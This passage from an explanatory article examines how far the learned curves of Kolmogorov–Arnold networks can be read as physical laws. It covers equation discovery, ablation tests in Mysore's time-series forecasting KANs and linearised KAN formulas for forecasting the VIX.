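The Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves, $u_t=-6uu_x-u_{xxx}$, contains a product, so the researchers had to supply $uu_x$. As noise rose from 1% to 10%, the learned coefficient went from −4.2 to −2.6, and a false term appeared. Yet the model predicted the motion of two solitary waves with the right speed and shape. In the true equation, the speed of a single wave of given height is proportional to the coefficient of $uu_x$, so −4.2 alone would make it 30% too slow. Presumably the false term or bends in the curves compensated. The learned coefficient therefore can't be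 read as a measurement of the physical constant, even though the model predicted the waves well.

### What a short list of terms assumes

Each restriction selects one model from the many that fit, and each rests on a different assumption. KANDy assumes the researcher has already listed the right combinations of variables. SINDy-KANs assume every step of the calculation is a short sum of library functions. The free-form version of higher-order KANDy assumes the law contains no products of different quantities. If the assumption is true, the equation can hold far beyond the data, but there is no reason to expect this of an unrestricted spline.

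Data on the attractor may not reveal a false assumption. In the population example, a regression on $1$, $x$ and $x^2$ returns $f$ with no error. It would also return $f$, with the same perfect fit, if the population followed $g$ and could not survive below about 0.06. A researcher would have to observe a population that starts below 0.18 to tell which law is right.

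## Time-series forecasting: testing curves by removing them

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a particular curve by removing it and measuring how much worse the predictions get, even when the data don't determine which equation is right. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) applies this test to KANs that forecast weather, solar power and other time series.

A month earlier, Mysore (2026) had written in *DecompKAN* that domain experts could inspect any edge function "to validate physical plausibility or flag failure modes". The curves looked wavy in a weather model and step-like in a model of body sensors. But each curve's input was a learned mixture of 16 consecutive measurements, rather than a temperature or heart rate, and no expert knows what a curve for such a mixture should look like.

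The later paper therefore aims for faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other.

### A linear forecast with a correction

Mysore's model starts from a linear forecast. Two KANs, one for the smoothed trend and one for the remaining fluctuations, add corrections:

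$$\hat y = f_{\text{lin}}(x)+g_{\text{trend}}(x)\,f_{\text{trend}}(x)+g_{\text{resid}}(x)\,f_{\text{resid}}(x)$$

Each gate $g$ is between 0 and 1, and a penalty during training favours closed gates. With a history of 336 time steps, the model cuts each component into 41 overlapping patches of 16 steps and turns every patch into 32 numbers. The first layer of each KAN therefore has 1,312 inputs and, with 64 nodes, 83,968 curves.

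To link a curve to past time steps, Mysore multiplies its output $a_e$ by the forecast's sensitivity to that output:

$$C_e=a_e\,\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial a_e}$$

The average size of the derivative of $C_e$ with respect to each past measurement then shows which time steps the edge responds to. In a test series, each value depended on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier. The method scored 0.44 out of 1 at finding these two steps, compared with 0.07 for random guesses and 0.53 for integrated gradients, a standard method for whole models. The test combined all the edges, so it did not check the attribution for any single edge. It also counted only two positions as correct, although the model forecast 16 steps ahead and the later steps depend on other positions.

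Mysore ranks edges by range, the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve on its grid. The range can be calculated without data, but it includes parts of the curve that the data never reach. Stretching a node's incoming curves also changes their ranges without changing the forecast.

### Taking curves out

The paper defines three interventions. Zeroing replaces an edge's whole output with 0. Spline removal deletes the spline and keeps the SiLU term. Mean replacement substitutes the edge's average output, but the paper gives no results for it. The paper measures an intervention's effect as the change in mean squared error when the network forecasts the test data without retraining.

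On the weather data, zeroing the 50 top-ranked edges of the KAN for fluctuations raised the error by 0.00022, or 0.15%. Zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked edges made no difference, nor did zeroing 50 random edges, on average over 50 draws. Over three training seeds, the effect of the top edges was statistically significant for weather, solar power and one set of electricity-transformer data, but not for the body sensors. Mysore also randomized all the KAN weights as a control, and the effect disappeared.

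The random edges are a weak comparison, because most first-layer curves in this kind of model are nearly flat. A stricter comparison would use random edges whose outputs are as large as those of the top 50.

Removing any one of the three top-ranked curves barely changed the weather forecast's error. Removing the first, an S-shape, changed it by less than one part in a million. Removing the second, which oscillates, slightly improved the forecast. Removing the third raised the error by 0.01%, about as much as removing the top five together. Removing the top 50 edges had only 2.1% of the effect of removing both KANs, and removing the top 5,000 had 35%. Studying the few curves in a figure would therefore reveal very little about the forecast.

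For the top 20 edges, removing only the splines had 41% of the effect of zeroing the edges entirely. Mysore takes this as evidence that the learned shape matters. But a spline also sets the curve's height and slope. If a spline equals $2+0.1\sin z$, removing it mostly subtracts the constant 2. Replacing each curve with its best-fitting straight line would be a better test of whether the bends matter.

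Networks other than KANs can also survive the removal of weak parts. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, pruning the least active 20 to 25% of a KAN's 884,736 edge functions did almost no harm, and an ordinary perceptron tolerated a comparable amount of pruning.

### Zeroing the KANs or training without them

On the eight benchmarks, the gated KAN had a lower error than a linear-only model on five, a higher error on two and the same error on one. The difference was large only for solar power, at 11%. A version with perceptrons in place of the KANs had an error within 2% of the gated KAN's on every benchmark. Mysore presents interpretability, not accuracy, as the reason to use KANs.

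Mysore also made four artificial series: a sine wave, a mixture of two sines and a triangle wave, a threshold process whose rule depends on the sign of the last value, and a series that switches between the first two every 500 steps. On the switching series, the gated KAN's error was 0.0115, 59% below the linear model's 0.0280. On the threshold process, the linear model's error was slightly lower (0.986 against 0.990), but the difference is well within the variation between seeds.

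Without a penalty, the average gate opening rose from 0.49 for the sine wave to 0.72 for the switching series, which Mysore attributes to growing complexity. With a light penalty, the gate opened wider for the threshold process (0.14) than for the switching series (0.06), so the ranking of the series depends on the penalty. The opening is also hard to interpret because halving a gate and doubling its KAN's output leaves the forecast unchanged. Mysore therefore also measures the size of the correction relative to the forecast. In one run on the threshold process, the correction was 48% of the forecast's size, yet removing the KANs raised the error by only 0.04%.

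The paper's figures also allow a comparison between zeroing the KANs in a trained model and training a linear model from the start:

| Data | Error of full model | KANs zeroed after training | Linear model trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.0026 | 0.0051 | 0.0027 |
| Switching series | 0.011 | 0.154 | 0.028 |
| Weather | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Solar power | 0.182 | 0.272 | 0.204 |

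Zeroing the KANs nearly doubles the error on the sine wave, so the trained model depends on them. But the task does not require them, since a linear model trained alone is almost as accurate. With a light gate penalty, the model stopped using its KANs on this series and lost no accuracy. For solar power, zeroing the KANs raises the error by 50%, while the error of a linear model trained alone is only 12% higher than the full model's. Zeroing does more damage because the full model's linear part was trained together with the KANs and is not retrained when they are removed. Retraining without the curves is therefore a better test of whether the data contain a nonlinear pattern.

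### Backups, cancellation and values outside the grid

A removal test can miss an important curve if another curve has the same effect. Suppose two curves each add 2 to a node's sum, and the next curve is flat above 1. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does. Mysore's patches make such duplication likely because they overlap, with most measurements appearing in two patches.

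Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by removing the main components first and then measuring which others have become more important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that their opposition weakens when the signal does, which hides part of the loss without anything new switching on. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) offers some reassurance, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. This helps less in the weather KAN, where the effect is spread over thousands of edges.

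The opposite error is also possible. In the earlier example of mixing, one unit carried $x^2+5x$ and another $-5x$. Zeroing the second curve leaves an unwanted $5x$ in the output and makes the predictions much worse. In an equivalent network, the first unit carries $x^2$ and the second carries zero, so zeroing the second curve changes nothing. The two networks make identical predictions before the removal, so its effect can depend on how training happened to divide the function between the units.

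Zeroing an edge can also push a later curve's inputs outside their training range. Suppose an edge always outputs between 4 and 6, and the other edges into its node add between −1 and 1. The next curve's inputs ranged from 3 to 7 in training, but after zeroing they range from −1 to 1. If its spline doesn't cover those values, only the SiLU term remains, and the error reflects an untrained part of the network as well as the missing information.

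In Mysore's earlier experiments, a spline KAN had 6 to 37 times less error than a perceptron on simple repeating signals. But when Mysore added a slow upward trend, which carried test values past the grid, the perceptron did better in nine of ten trials.

Mean replacement would keep the node in the example between 4 and 6. It would also remove the influence of a curve's arbitrary height, which affects the result when the curve is set to zero. But no replacement value is neutral. *TempShap* (2026) tests rankings of past measurements by deleting them from a forecaster's input. One ranking method beat a rival in 24 of 27 runs when the deleted values were replaced with averages, but in only 3 when they were replaced with estimates based on the remaining measurements. Some of those estimates were poor on one of the three datasets, so neither count is conclusive.

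### From the model to the process

If a removal test avoids all these problems and the forecast still gets much worse, the forecast depends on the curve, but the curve may not describe a physical cause. For example, a solar forecast may depend heavily on yesterday's output at the same hour, but yesterday's output does not cause today's, and both depend on the sun.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar choice for Shapley values, which can explain either the model or the data. Which is better depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and König, 2022) argues that a machine-learning model as a whole can represent properties of the phenomenon, but its individual parts do not. On this view, a faithful account of one edge is useful for auditing a network,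 but learning about the weather requires looking at the whole model. Mysore likewise limits the results to effects inside the model.

With simulated data, researchers can test the link to the process directly. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) generates two histories with the same starting point and random shocks, changing only one parameter of the process, such as how fast it returns to its average. It then compares the change in the forecast with the change in the true future. Mysore could run the same test on the threshold process by changing its coefficient for positive values.

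### Straight lines for the VIX

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices. In *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) forecast its next daily value with small two-layer KANs. The inputs to their curves are earlier values of the VIX and averages of those values, so they have a clear meaning, unlike the inputs to Mysore's curves.

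The learned curves were almost straight, so Cho and colleagues replaced each one with a straight line or with zero. The $R^2$ on later data changed by at most 0.0005, so the bends contributed almost nothing to average accuracy. Mysore's study lacks this straight-line test. The bends could still matter on rare days of panic, and scoring days with a high VIX separately would show whether they do.

With straight lines throughout, the network reduces to a linear formula, and stretching or flipping its curves no longer affects the reading. For training data from 2004 to 2015, one formula was

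$$\hat V_t=0.8297\,V_{t-1}+0.1477\,V_w+0.4756$$

where $V_{t-1}$ is the previous day's value and $V_w$ the average of the last five days. Its $R^2$ of 0.931 sounds impressive, but simply repeating yesterday's value scores 0.929. A standard linear model with daily, weekly and monthly averages scores 0.930. Measured by squared error, the KAN improves on repetition by 3.0% in this period and by 0.7% in the most recent one.

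Cho and colleagues see mean reversion in the formula, the known tendency of the VIX to return to its usual level. Subtracting yesterday's value from both sides gives the predicted change:

$$\hat V_t-V_{t-1}=0.1477\,(V_w-V_{t-1})+(0.4756-0.0226\,V_{t-1})$$

They base their reading on the first term and treat the second as noise because it averages close to zero. But the first term only pulls the VIX towards last week's average, so it is zero if the VIX has stood at 40 all week. The second term, $0.0226\,(21.0-V_{t-1})$, pulls the VIX towards 21 and in this case predicts a fall of 0.43 points. This second term represents long-run mean reversion, and it averages close to zero simply because the VIX fluctuates around its own average.

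That long-run level differs between the formulas. Setting all the inputs equal to the forecast gives 21.0 for training data up to 2015, 18.2 for data up to 2017 and 13.5 for data up to 2019. The difference hardly shows in one-day forecasts, but it would in longer ones. From a steady 40, the first formula predicts a fall of about 6 points over 21 trading days, and the last predicts a fall of less than 3. Comparing these longer forecasts with what happened would test mean reversion much better than another one-day $R^2$.

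The researchers also looked for the leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to rise when share prices fall. A one-layer KAN received the first forecast and the previous day's share return, and its curve for the return sloped downwards in eight of nine cases. When they replaced the curves with lines, the steepest slope was −0.066, at which a 3% fall in share prices adds only 0.2 points to the forecast. The familiar leverage effect is largely a same-day relation. The curve instead shows what the return adds the next day, because yesterday's VIX already reflects yesterday's share prices.

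Adding returns improved $R^2$ by 0.0002 to 0.0017. Some of that gain could come from the second network rescaling the first forecast. To isolate the effect of the returns, the researchers could train the same network once without them and once with returns from randomly chosen blocks of other dates. If the real returns gave no better forecasts than those from other dates, the downward slope would not be evidence of a leverage effect. Their data end in December 2023, so they could freeze all the formulas and run these comparisons on almost three years of newer prices.
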